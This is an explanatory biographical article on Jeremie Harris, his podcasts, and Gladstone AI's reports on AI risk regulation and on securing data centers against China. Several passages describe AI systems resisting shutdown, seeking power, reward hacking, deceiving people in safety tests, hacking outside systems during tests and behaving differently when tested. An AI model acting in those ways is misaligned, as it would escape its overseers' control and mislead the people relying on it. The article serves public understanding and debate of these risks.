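# Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI as co-host of Last Week in AI

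## Who Jeremie Harris is and what he does on the podcast

Jeremie Harris is a Canadian former physicist and startup founder who co-hosts *Last Week in AI*, a weekly news podcast, with Andrey Kurenkov. He also co-founded Gladstone AI, which briefs governments on the dangers of advanced AI and wrote a report on them for the US State Department in 2024. Listeners can write to the show at a Gladstone address.

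### The show

Kurenkov had been running the podcast for almost three years before Harris joined. It grew out of Skynet Today, a website he started in late 2017 while at Stanford University. Kurenkov said on the podcast in May 2024 that much of the press coverage of AI back then had seemed sensationalist or inaccurate to him, and that the site's articles took recent headlines and explained what was wrong with them. Writing those articles meant keeping up with the news, so a newsletter followed in mid-2018 and the podcast in March 2020, with Sharon Zhou as the first co-host. Kurenkov finished his Stanford doctorate in 2023. He works at Astrocade, a startup that, according to SuperDataScience's *AGI Could Be Near*, aims to let anyone make video games with AI.

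Each episode covers the week's stories under fixed headings: tools and apps, applications and business, projects and open source, research, policy and safety, and synthetic media and art. Many of the open-source items are about models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Kurenkov has estimated that an episode covers about 35 articles, while most podcasts cover a few.

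The episode notes of Last Week in AI (2023) list research before policy, but by the summer of 2026 policy usually came before research. One August episode opened with 74 minutes of policy because several companies' models had just hacked outside computer systems during tests. The listing for Last Week in AI's *Fable 5.1, Astra Tease, Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) shows that five episodes from July to September 2026 ran between 75 minutes and just under two hours. The show has also become more commercial. In 2024 Kurenkov was still resisting sponsors because he liked doing the show for fun, but the 2026 notes include thanks to a software company, a conference and a meal delivery service.

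### From quantum physics to SharpestMinds

Harris earned a master's degree in physics at the University of Toronto in 2013 and then began a doctorate on the foundations of quantum mechanics. He held a Vanier scholarship, a prestigious Canadian award for graduate research, and published in journals such as *Nature Physics*, according to his author biography at Hachette Australia. He left in 2016, after completing most of the doctorate, to start a company.

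The company did badly at first. In SuperDataScience's *AGI* (2022), an interview with the podcaster Jon Krohn, Harris described how he and his brother, who had finished a doctorate, built an elaborate restaurant recommendation engine under the name Yazabi. He called it "a product that no one actually wants" and said they took far too long to find that out. Several more failures taught them to talk to users. Many of their friends from graduate school were physicists with poor job prospects who wanted to retrain, which led to SharpestMinds, a mentoring company for people trying to enter data science and machine learning.

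SharpestMinds used income share agreements, in which a student pays nothing upfront and hands over a percentage of their salary after finding a job. Harris liked that teachers earned money only if their teaching worked, but he thought coding bootcamps had weakened this incentive by enrolling hundreds of students, since those who found jobs could cover the losses from those who didn't. His company instead paired each student with one working professional, whose pay depended on that student getting a job. People good enough to teach machine learning can earn several times as much at Google, but a share of a future salary gave them a reason to spend time on a beginner who couldn't afford to pay them upfront.

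Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley startup investor, backed the company. The Hachette biography credits the company with more than 500 alumni and $15 million in new salaries, figures best read as publicity.

### A data science podcast turns to AI risk

Harris's first podcast, *Mind the Machines*, was an offshoot of SharpestMinds. He made five episodes, mostly career advice for people moving into data science. The founder of Towards Data Science, a widely read publication on the blogging site Medium, then proposed joining forces, and the show took the publication's name.

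The subject of Harris's podcast changed while he was still at SharpestMinds. In Looney's *What Do We Do When Humanization Fails?*, a transcript of a joint episode with the software company Dataiku, Harris told his hosts that his latest season had been about AI safety. He explained why in terms of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

Harris began with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people start optimizing for it. His example was Twitter. A company that wants engaged users chooses to maximize clicks on ads, learns which content draws them, and ends up with more clicks and possibly a worse product. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Harris argued that the better a system is at optimizing, the more important it is to choose a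 target that stays harmless when pursued single-mindedly.

From there he moved to instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals require some of the same intermediate steps. A highly intelligent system tasked with making paper clips cannot make any if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also needs materials, and therefore control over more and more of its surroundings. Harris granted that the example sounds ridiculous, but nearly any goal would give a capable system the same reasons to avoid being turned off and to seek control. The argument leads to the concern about loss of control, the possibility that an advanced AI system escapes human efforts to direct, contain or stop it. The argument lacks evidence that real systems would reason this way.

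Harris was less sure of the politics. Talking about armed drones, he said that every country has an incentive to compete, which leads to a race to the bottom on safety. He thought the answer had to be some form of coordination, but admitted that he had no clear idea how to bring it about.

By April 2022, when Harris spoke to Krohn, AI safety had become his job. He and his brother Edouard had founded the company Mercurius, and he had briefed senior people in the Canadian Cabinet, the UK Cabinet Office and the US Departments of State, Homeland Security and Defense. He sent many cold emails to get such meetings. His work addressed what happens when AI systems grow tenfold every year, and he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) would very likely exist by 2030 or 2035.

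In the interview, AGI meant a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can. Gladstone's later report for the State Department defined it more strictly, as AI that outperforms humans across all economically and strategically relevant domains. Harris saw GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as the turning point because one system could suddenly do many different things. He divided the problem into technical alignment and policy, and his main policy concern was countries that might build such systems less carefully. He expected the world to eventually treat AI as a risk in the same class as nuclear and biological weapons. But he also thought that AGI, if built correctly, could be the one thing with a robust chance of preventing other catastrophes, and he advised listeners to read the skeptics too.

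The podcast always covered more than AI safety. Of the twelve episodes numbered 119 to 130, only two are mainly about safety, one on whether the US and China can cooperate on it and the other number 130. The rest deal with things like synthetic data, tiny sensors and AI on the blockchain. Still, when Harris devoted an episode that year to ordinary trends in data science, he introduced it as a change from the usual coverage of cutting-edge AI and its emerging risks.

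Harris's brother was the guest on episode 130, released on 12 October 2022. In the notes to Towards Data Science's *New Research* (2022), Harris argued that recent breakthroughs had come from scaling, meaning larger models, more data and more processing power. Researchers measure this processing power as training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Harris wrote that studies by the leading labs had found no clear limit to the gains from scaling. If scaling led to systems that matched or exceeded humans at general reasoning, he argued, those systems might be inherently dangerous because they would tend to seek power whatever their task.

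This repeats the paper clip argument and adds research. Alex Turner led the first major theoretical study of power-seeking, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Edouard Harris extended it with experiments, and Jeremie Harris presented the result as apparently the first experimental evidence that highly advanced AI would seek power by default. Listeners had reason to be careful with that description, because Jeremie was assessing new work by his brother and business partner, and nobody in 2022 had such an advanced system to experiment on.

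In the next and last episode of Towards Data Science, Harris gave his own view of two years of AI progress and what it meant for safety and the future of humanity. The episode notes include references to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that lists reward hacking among the field's open problems, and to the careers site 80,000 Hours. They also announce a successor, the Gladstone AI podcast, which was to take one new model a week and explain its uses, its potential for malicious use and its implications for alignment.

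### Mercurius and Gladstone AI

Mercurius is almost certainly the earlier name of Gladstone AI. The first name was in use in April 2022, and in October Harris introduced Edouard as one of his co-founders at Gladstone AI. The brothers founded both companies, and both companies worked on AI safety. Penguin Random House's *Jeremie Harris*, a later author page, lists Gladstone directly after SharpestMinds and mentions briefings to officials in the same three countries. Much of this evidence would also fit a second company with the same founders.

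According to the 2023 program of the Vancouver Writers Fest, Gladstone's purpose is to address sources of catastrophic risk from the development of advanced AI. When Harris introduced himself on Last Week in AI in early 2024, he listed its areas of work as national security, alignment (preventing AI from acting in harmful ways people didn't intend), export controls (government limits on selling chips, equipment or technology abroad) and weaponization (people using AI to design or carry out attacks). He added that this work had led the company to think of AI as potentially like a weapon of mass destruction, or as a help in making one.

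### Joining *Last Week in AI*

Harris became co-host in February 2023. Kurenkov had paused the show because Zhou had moved on and he had nobody to talk to. It returned after four months, on 5 February, with episode 110, Last Week in AI's *We're back! ChatGPT, ChatGPT, ChatGPT, and some other stuff* (2023). The episode notes mention "a new co-host" without naming him, but Kurenkov said in 2024 that Harris joined straight after the pause. By 13 May the notes were advertising "Jeremie's new book", *Quantum Physics Made Me Do It*. The timing suited both men, since Harris had ended his own podcast at about the time Kurenkov's paused. The show also returned two months after ChatGPT came out, and its audience, which Kurenkov remembered as tiny in the first couple of years, began to grow.

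Harris has missed a fair number of episodes. Krohn, who had interviewed him in 2022, filled in several times, including for number 184 of Last Week in AI (2024). Daliana Liu, who hosts a podcast about data science careers, replaced him in May 2024 while he was on vacation. Daniel Bashir filled in for number 220 of Last Week in AI (2025) in August 2025, and Michelle Lee for two episodes that November, beginning with Last Week in AI's *GPT 5.1, Kimi K2 Thinking, Remote Labor Index* (2025). Harris has remained a co-host, and he and Kurenkov hosted all five episodes from July to early September 2026 together. They recorded the last of these, number 256, on 3 September, and it was still the newest episode on 22 September.

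Kurenkov runs the production. He opens the show, and in 2024 he was still editing it himself, which took a couple of hours a week. When episode 250 came out late in the summer of 2026, he apologized to subscribers of Last Week in AI (2026), explaining that the release had failed to save and that his day job had also forced him to neglect the newsletter.

The hosts divide topics less strictly on air. Harris tends to cover hardware and security, and one reviewer of Last Week in AI asked for more of his deep dives into technical details. In the February 2026 episode *Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-codex, Seedance 2.0, GLM-5*, he explained that a company could save half its compute budget by bringing its hardware in-house if its supplier's margin is 50 percent. Kurenkov also covers safety. In the same episode, he explained alignment research from Anthropic in which the model misbehaved because it had become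 bad at its task, rather than because it was pursuing a forbidden goal.

Harris and Kurenkov approach such findings with what Kurenkov called in 2024 "opposite views" on the largest risks. Harris worries that AI could exterminate humanity. Kurenkov is very skeptical that even human-level AI would have a realistic way to do so, and worries more about scams, misinformation and people who withdraw into romances with chatbots.

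## The 2024 report for the State Department and the objections to it

Harris makes his most detailed case about AI risk in *Defense in Depth*, a report that Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department and published on 11 March 2024. He wrote it with his brother Edouard and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. They wanted the government to license the most advanced AI systems and to forbid the training of any above a certain size. The government paid for the report, but a disclaimer on the first page states that the report does not represent the government's views. Egan reported for CNN, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, that a State Department official had stressed the same point.

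### How the report came about

The brothers began briefing US officials in 2021. According to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many of them agreed that the risks were significant but said that dealing with them was another team's job. Late that year the Harrises found an office that accepted the job, the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams already dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In October 2022, after briefings from Jeremie Harris and Beall, the bureau put out a tender for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

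The report took thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than 200 people. They included officials in the US, the UK and Canada, staff at cloud companies and safety organizations, and people at frontier labs, the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Harris said in the GZERO interview *Avoiding extinction* that Gladstone had also sought out skeptics, and that government experts on weapons of mass destruction had tried to find weak points in its analysis and recommendations.

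Gladstone delivered the report on 26 February 2024. Time reported that it was 247 pages long. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote a long review of the published version, counted 284 pages, or 161 without the appendixes, acknowledgments and references. The published version was probably longer than the delivered one, but these counts don't prove it.

The State Department did not tell Time what it had decided about monitoring AI. In June, The Washington Times (2024) quoted a statement in which the department acknowledged "differing views" on how urgent the risk was and promised to keep working on it with other agencies.

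### Weaponization, loss of control and the race between labs

In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) describe two dangers and a race between companies that makes both worse. One danger is weaponization, in which they include biological, chemical and cyber attacks, disinformation campaigns and drone swarms. A companion document describes a scenario in which someone crashes the North American electric grid with a single typed command. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* noted that no AI system could fully carry out such attacks in early 2024, though there were early signs of progress.

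On loss of control, the report adapts for officials the argument about instrumental convergence that Harris had been making on podcasts. Developers have no reliable way to ensure that a system has the goals they intended, and an AGI with the wrong goals would be dangerous because it would be so good at achieving them. The report adds deceiving people to the ways an AGI might gain power. Once it matched or exceeded human abilities, people might be unable to stop it.

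Krietzberg reported in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* that the report's authors acknowledged in the full text that there was no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI would behave dangerously, or that it would behave safely. They relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, an approach they said had "significant limitations." Harris sounded more confident when he told CNN that a growing body of evidence, including research from the top AI conferences, suggested that AIs could become uncontrollable above some threshold of capability.

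Mowshowitz, who broadly shares Gladstone's worries, thought this account of loss of control was too narrow. He argued that even if alignment works, people competing with each other may give AI systems more and more power because each step benefits whoever takes it. Humanity could then lose control without any system disobeying its developers.

The labs are racing because the first company to reach AGI would probably collect most of the profits. Each lab therefore has a reason to build larger systems as fast as it can and little immediate reason to spend money on safety or security. Weak security makes it easier for someone to steal a model and use it as a weapon, and neglecting alignment makes loss of control more likely. Harris told GZERO that many executives and employees at the labs wanted a more balanced approach, which he saw as an opportunity for the government.

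The interviews are the report's most original evidence but also its weakest. Gladstone asked experts at frontier labs how likely it was that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Gladstone later disclosed on X that it had asked only five to ten people, and that those working on the most advanced systems had given the higher numbers. The question was also vague. Mowshowitz noted that an election result could count as such an effect. The year passed without an AI catastrophe, as even the most worried of these experts had thought it probably would.

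Mowshowitz had a similar complaint about the quotations. Gladstone spoke to about 200 people and quoted three of them on how unprepared the labs were for loss of control. A skeptic could assume these were the three most worried people interviewed. Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage of the interviewees agreed with them, and concluded that the report would not persuade an informed skeptic.

### The five lines of effort

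The plan has five parts, which the authors call lines of effort. They overlap on purpose, so that other safeguards remain if one fails:

1. Within one to three years, the executive branch sets up an AI Observatory to follow developments, a task force to oversee interim rules for developers, and controls on the supply of advanced chips.
2. The government prepares for emergencies by training officials, working out warning signs and writing contingency plans.
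3. It funds research on alignment and security and develops standards for both.
4. Congress creates a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to license advanced AI, and makes developers liable under civil and criminal law.
5. The US and its partners write the safeguards into international law, create an International AI Agency to verify compliance, and jointly control the AI supply chain.

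The report's most radical proposal is the licensing agency. Frontier companies would need its permission to train and deploy new models, and training a model above a higher threshold would be illegal. In an emergency, the agency could suspend licenses and halt AI development generally. Companies could sue for their losses if these measures turned out to be unjustified.

The report also recommended that the government "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time for violations. Edouard Harris told Time that this was an extremely challenging recommendation to make, and that Gladstone had spent a lot of time looking for alternatives. Gladstone made it because users can cheaply remove a model's safety training once they have its weights. A company also cannot take back published weights if it later discovers that the model is dangerous.

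Harris and his co-authors had the most confidence in controlling chips. The US could grant export licenses only for chips with built-in technology that detects whether they are being used for a large training run. They wrote that this approach could fail if strict controls strengthened foreign chip industries, or if better algorithms made it possible to train dangerous models on far fewer chips. They suggested that the new agency could look into blocking the publication of research on more efficient algorithms, but conceded that this might harm US industry and might not be feasible.

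### Breakout timelines and compute tiers

A breakout timeline is the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a model equal to the current best. The term is similar to one in nuclear arms control, where breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. A regulator decides how much warning the government needs, then limits unlicensed computing power so that nobody can catch up faster. The report gives the example of an 18-month target for a model equivalent to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, under worst-case assumptions.

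A rough calculation for GPT-4 illustrates such a target. One estimate puts the model's training compute at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, so a developer would have to perform about 1.17×10^24 operations a month to finish in exactly 18 months. According to Nesov, in *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^21 operations a month when it runs at 40 percent of its maximum speed. The developer would therefore need roughly 1,170 H100s, and would take longer than 18 months with fewer.

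If, in the worst case, better algorithms cut the necessary compute to a tenth, about 117 chips would be enough, and the regulator would have to lower the limit accordingly. Hardware has also improved. By Nesov's figures, 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips perform 5×10^26 operations a month, so they could repeat GPT-4's training run in about 30 hours.

The report also sorts models into tiers by training compute. A model can reach Tier 3 in another way, by scoring 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic subjects. In Mowshowitz's account, the tiers look like this:

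| Tier | Training compute | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10^23 FLOP | No license needed | |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer must check the MMLU score | |
| 3 | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, or 70 percent on MMLU | Developer needs a license | GPT-3.5 |
| 4 | Above 10^25 FLOP | Too risky to develop for now | GPT-4 |

Time described the example somewhat differently, with the ban starting just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. That doesn't fit a limit of 10^25 FLOP, because GPT-4 is estimated to have used twice that much. A cluster of 100,000 GB200s passes 10^25 FLOP in about 15 hours, so current frontier models would almost certainly fall far inside Tier 4.

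### Objections to the thresholds

Mowshowitz approved of the tiers in principle but found the numbers much too strict. A leak of GPT-3.5 would not have mattered much by 2024, and a ban at 10^25 FLOP would have set the limit below models that companies were already selling. Mowshowitz would have required developers to protect their weights only at 10^25 or, more realistically, 10^26 FLOP, and thought 10^27 the lowest sane threshold for a ban. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act requires them to notify regulators and run tests above 10^25, but neither bans models at those levels.

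Edouard Harris replied that Mowshowitz had misread the numbers. He said they were examples of how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, and that any specific recommendation would soon have been out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but warned that people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway, so Gladstone should have used ones it would actually choose. Harris is right about what the report says, since its executive summary leaves the thresholds to regulators. But he addressed only the numbers. The plan still includes a ban above some threshold, and he did not respond to the criticism of the interviews.

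Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, a company that releases open models, objected to licensing at any threshold. In *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a submission to the US Commerce Department, he calculated that the MMLU criterion alone would cover at least about 250 open models. He called compute a coarse proxy for risk because it measures the size of a training run, while the danger depends on what the model can do and the defenses against it. He also expected licensing to face problems in court because American judges are wary of rules that require permission to publish.

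Goodhart's law, which Harris had used to explain AI risk on podcasts, also applies to compute limits. If legislation restricts large training runs, companies have a strong reason to get more out of small ones, and compute becomes a worse measure of danger. The authors partly anticipated this when they worried about better algorithms and planned for regulators to update the thresholds. But regulators would have to keep lowering the thresholds, which is politically much harder than raising them.

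### Objections to a ban on open weights

Greg Allen, who directed an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Time that he sympathized with the concern about open models but doubted that a US ban would reach far enough. Developers might move to Europe. The report's planned treaty is meant to address this, but it depends on other countries agreeing. Mowshowitz asked why China would sign and found no answer in the report.

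Brooks returned to the subject in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). By then he agreed with much of what Edouard Harris had said about open models, conceding that people can remove the safeguards, sometimes trivially, and that a developer may be unable to withdraw the models. He still opposed restricting them without confident evidence of serious harm, because restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few large companies. He would accept independent testing before release if necessary.

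The two men mostly disagree about who has to prove their case. Brooks puts the burden on those who want to restrict a useful technology. In a separate discussion of when AGI might arrive, Edouard Harris had granted that anyone who predicts it will come soon should have to prove it, but he argued that when it comes to preparing, the burden should fall on those who want to do nothing. His argument works well for inexpensive preparations such as training officials, but it is weaker for a ban on publishing weights, which has major drawbacks even if the danger never appears.

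### Hype and present harms

David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, viewed the report more favorably. He told Krietzberg that there was "a lot of hype" around AI but also many real threats, and he liked the five lines of effort, especially the protection of the supply chain. But he thought AGI was still a long way off and did not want the government to neglect algorithmic bias, deepfakes and disinformation. He also expected international rules on AI to be among the hardest to create.

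Bader's doubts about AGI rested partly on how often the models of early 2024 made things up, and progress since then has weakened that argument. His point about present harms doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. The report sets those harms aside, but several of its proposals, such as better training for officials and contingency plans, would also help with them.

### What has happened since

Allen also told Time that the government was extremely unlikely to ban large training runs "absent some kind of exogenous shock." At first, federal policy moved even further from Gladstone's proposals than he had predicted. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025, which ended the 10^26 reporting threshold. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the Biden administration's actions on AI as dangerous and warns against "onerous regulation." Trump also rescinded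 a Biden-era framework for AI exports and began promoting American AI abroad, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. One of Gladstone's ideas about chips did survive in a milder form. The Action Plan calls for exploring ways to verify where exported AI chips are, according to IAPS, a research institute.

In 2026, the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, alarmed officials. Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* recounts how the US banned exports of Mythos and a related model, Fable, and security experts protested. By August, the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has analyzed an executive order that asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models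 for up to 30 days before release. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, called the result "our new ad hoc licensing regime."

This is closer to Gladstone's licensing agency than Allen expected, but it controls releases, while Gladstone also wanted to control training. The executive order also selects models by their cyber capabilities, which meets Brooks's objection that compute is a weak indicator of danger, but the threshold is classified, so outsiders can't check it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' own thresholds also differ so much that third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. The 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally favored using several types of threshold and did not want governments or companies to set them alone.

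The report's critics in 2024 mostly overlooked another drawback of government control. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and divert money and attention from fixing the vulnerable computer systems that make AI-enabled attacks so dangerous.

In August 2026 Congress was still weighing many measures, according to ARI, while three states had passed laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for federal institutions that can evaluate frontier systems and identify emerging risks. This is closer to Gladstone's proposed AI Observatory than to its proposed licensing agency.

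Evidence about how AI systems behave has also grown. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly observed models deceiving people in safety tests, and in the summer of 2026 several companies' models hacked outside computer systems during tests.

In 2024 Gladstone had to rely on theory and much weaker systems, so this strengthens its case. But the evidence doesn't show that a model would seek power for its own ends outside a test, which is what the argument for loss of control predicts. Some models also generate text noting that they are being tested, which makes it hard to tell how they would behave otherwise.

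## Harris's case for securing AI data centers against China

The State Department report had focused on rules for AI companies. A year later, the Harris brothers argued in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) that China could steal or sabotage the most important American AI research, and that neither the labs nor the government was ready to prevent it. They defined superintelligence as AI that is significantly more capable than humans at all tasks.

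Others had already proposed that the US government build such a system. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired, predicted in a widely read June 2024 essay that the government would take over the work. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, in a passage quoted by the Middle East Institute. The brothers spent twelve months finding out what such a project would need.

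They published the report in April 2025 and appeared that month on episode *#2311* of The Joe Rogan Experience, whose description links to the report. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview with the podcaster Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, they took no position on whether the US should launch a project. The report is less neutral, calling superintelligence a "historic opportunity" for America in its introduction.

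### The threat from China

The brothers consider China the main threat because it has the engineers, the electricity and, for now, the chips to compete in AI. Russia lacks the hardware and talent to train a frontier model, but it might be able to run a stolen one.

In the scenario that worries the Harris brothers most, an American lab comes visibly close to superintelligence. China copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the lab's remaining work and has its own companies finish developing superintelligence. Harris told Labenz that people inside the lab might notice only a training run with an unusual number of bugs. Some security specialists, including former officers of the National Security Agency (NSA), told the brothers that this was the most likely outcome if nothing changed.

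They therefore argue that the US has no real lead over China. US intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies do, so a breakthrough at OpenAI could reach the Chinese military before it reaches the Pentagon.

### Buildings, parts, staff and model weights

In November 2024 the brothers toured an AI data center with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. The operators thought an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable the $2 billion facility, and its head of security expected repairs to take at least six months. The brothers withheld the method and wrote that fixing the vulnerability would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. They told Labenz what seems to be the same story, but valued the facility at $10 billion.

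Data centers also depend on Chinese parts, such as transformers. A hostile manufacturer could hide a means of surveillance or sabotage in them, or deliver them late. The brothers expected China to supply its own projects first, since it had announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI infrastructure. News reports converted this to $137 billion, but the brothers preferred $275 billion, which adjusts for lower prices in China. Their figure is reasonable for buildings and wages but too high for anything China has to import, including advanced chips.

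TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the best American chips. Its factory in Arizona was expected to process 20,000 silicon wafers a month. If 80 percent of them are usable and each yields 60 H100s, the factory could make about 11.5 million H100s a year, provided it made nothing else. That is more than a 5-gigawatt data center could power. But the chips also need packaging, which connects them to memory and power, and almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity was in Taiwan. A packaging plant planned for Arizona would add only about a tenth of TSMC's target capacity when it opens in 2028.

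The claims about staff are the most sensitive. A senior researcher at a frontier lab told the brothers that well over half of such researchers came from abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officers said that China pressures people, including some American citizens of Chinese descent, through their relatives in China. Secrets can also be easy to pass on. Lab researchers believed that some ideas could make training ten times more efficient and be explained to another expert in only ten minutes.

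None of this shows how many researchers have given secrets away, and a policy based on ancestry would treat many innocent people as suspects. Harris himself raised this danger with Labenz, mentioning the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. The report proposes vetting foreign researchers so that labs can keep hiring them.

A former OpenAI researcher told the brothers about two security flaws. One could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said managers knew about both flaws and left them unfixed for months. The brothers want weights protected at the highest of the five security levels in a 2024 RAND report, a level meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. One expert they consulted estimated that even the fourth level would take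 18 months to two years to reach, and that the fifth would almost certainly require new buildings.

### How good the evidence is

The brothers spoke to more than 100 specialists, from cyber operatives to constitutional lawyers. Most are anonymous, and the brothers redacted many passages. This secrecy is reasonable for details of attacks, but it prevents readers from checking the central claim that all American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated," meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them. The claim relies heavily on the judgment of former defense and intelligence officials.

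Harris and his brother cite Chinese hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, and hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' encrypted data. These public cases show motive and skill, but none involves the weights of a frontier model. Lab insiders had told the brothers that such thefts happened regularly.

Harris had heard that someone at OpenAI felt reassured because no Chinese company had released an open model as good as OpenAI's, a common reason for doubting his claim. Harris pointed out that a government could steal a model and keep it on its own servers. He is right, but this also makes his claim very hard to disprove. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, recorded in February 2026, the hosts asked him what had changed since the report. He answered "less than I might have hoped"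 and mentioned no new theft of AI technology.

### What the brothers want done

Many of their recommendations are ordinary defensive measures. They say companies should have people with experience of sabotage operations examine a data center's design before construction starts. The NSA should help labs test their software, and the government should regularly brief labs on threats. The US should make more of the critical parts itself and put new sites far from cities. It should also exempt secure data centers and their power plants from some environmental reviews so they can open sooner.

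Harris is particularly concerned about what he calls one-way doors, early decisions that rule out good security later. For example, an eavesdropper may be able to read the signals that electronic equipment gives off, so servers need to stand some distance from the walls. Correcting this in a finished building means knocking down walls. In 2026 Harris said that getting such decisions right was often surprisingly cheap. His example that year was a site whose plans Chinese nationals had reviewed, which he said nobody could ever make secure. This is a much blunter rule than the vetting in the report.

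A full national project would go further, with the Department of Energy probably supervising and companies doing the daily work. Private investors would keep paying for more capable models, and the government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI. Several leaders would have to approve the riskiest training runs, and researchers could take warnings directly to the top leadership. The brothers want these checks early because a few people could otherwise gain more power than any leader in history.

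The project would also include offensive operations. The brothers argue that no defenses can keep out a determined state, so the US must be able to detect attacks and retaliate, and must slow China's progress toward superintelligence. They redacted the details of how, so outsiders cannot judge the riskiest part of the plan.

By February 2026 Harris was presenting offensive capabilities mainly as a deterrent. He said that if China could shut down the American power grid, the US needed to be able to do the same to Beijing and then turn the power back on. He called going to war with China crazy and said the US only needed to have the options.

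### Whether a national project would feed the race

In 2024 the brothers had blamed much of the danger on racing between labs and proposed a treaty. Now they wanted the US to build a large lead. They acknowledged that a superintelligence project would use too much electricity to hide, so China would know about it, speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American one. They thought sabotage was the most likely result but did not rule out nuclear war.

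Harris's main answer is that a lead over China gives a lab time to pause. If a lab finds that its next model can design biological weapons and needs to stop, a twelve-month lead lets it pause for about twelve months before China catches up. If China has already stolen the weights, the lab cannot pause at all without falling behind. The brothers therefore want the US to secure its labs before it pushes further toward superintelligence. They also believe that the race has already begun, and that private labs nearing superintelligence would provoke the same sabotage while having less protection against it.

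Harris has little hope for a treaty. He argued in 2026 that countries give up weapons when they lose little by it, as when nuclear powers made cuts that still left them able to destroy the planet several times over. An AI treaty would require inspections of computing hardware and close monitoring of algorithms, and he doesn't think the US and China trust each other enough for that. The report also cites Russia's violations of the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. But before those violations, Washington and Moscow had destroyed an entire class of missiles under that treaty, with inspections, so the record is better than Harris suggests.

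Labenz read the report as a warning against the project it describes. He argued that securing the project would require so much surveillance and concentrate so much power that the US should try to rebuild trust with China instead, even if the odds were poor. He said that Americans are much more like Chinese people than like AI systems, and thought that a reckless race would make loss of control more likely.

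The AI safety researcher Nate Soares goes further, arguing on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that superintelligent AI could kill everyone and that the US, China and other countries should join forces to stop it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building it first. Edouard Harris came close to conceding this when he told Labenz that under current conditions it wasn't clear that a superintelligence would give a country much of an advantage, because it would act independently.

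How much this matters depends on the probability of losing control of the system. The brothers asked twelve current and former frontier lab researchers, whose estimates typically ranged from 10 to 80 percent. In 2026 Jeremie Harris considered anything from 10 to 90 percent reasonable. Near the top of that range, a lead helps only if the US uses it to find a way to control the system or decides not to build it. The brothers want to keep open the option of not building it, and they write that better intelligence on China's progress could make that possible.

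Soares and Labenz have a much stronger case against sabotage and a national race than against better security. Background checks and safer components don't threaten China. They would also be useful under a treaty, since countries that agreed to stop would still have to protect their existing models. The brothers told Labenz that most of their measures made sense even without a national project.

But securing data centers against China does not end the race among American companies. In February 2026, Labenz pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had just released competing models on the same day, although both had struggled to test them for dangerous abilities. He didn't see China as the reason. Harris agreed that the labs were "racing to the bottom" but said the government couldn't restrain them without first dealing with international competition.

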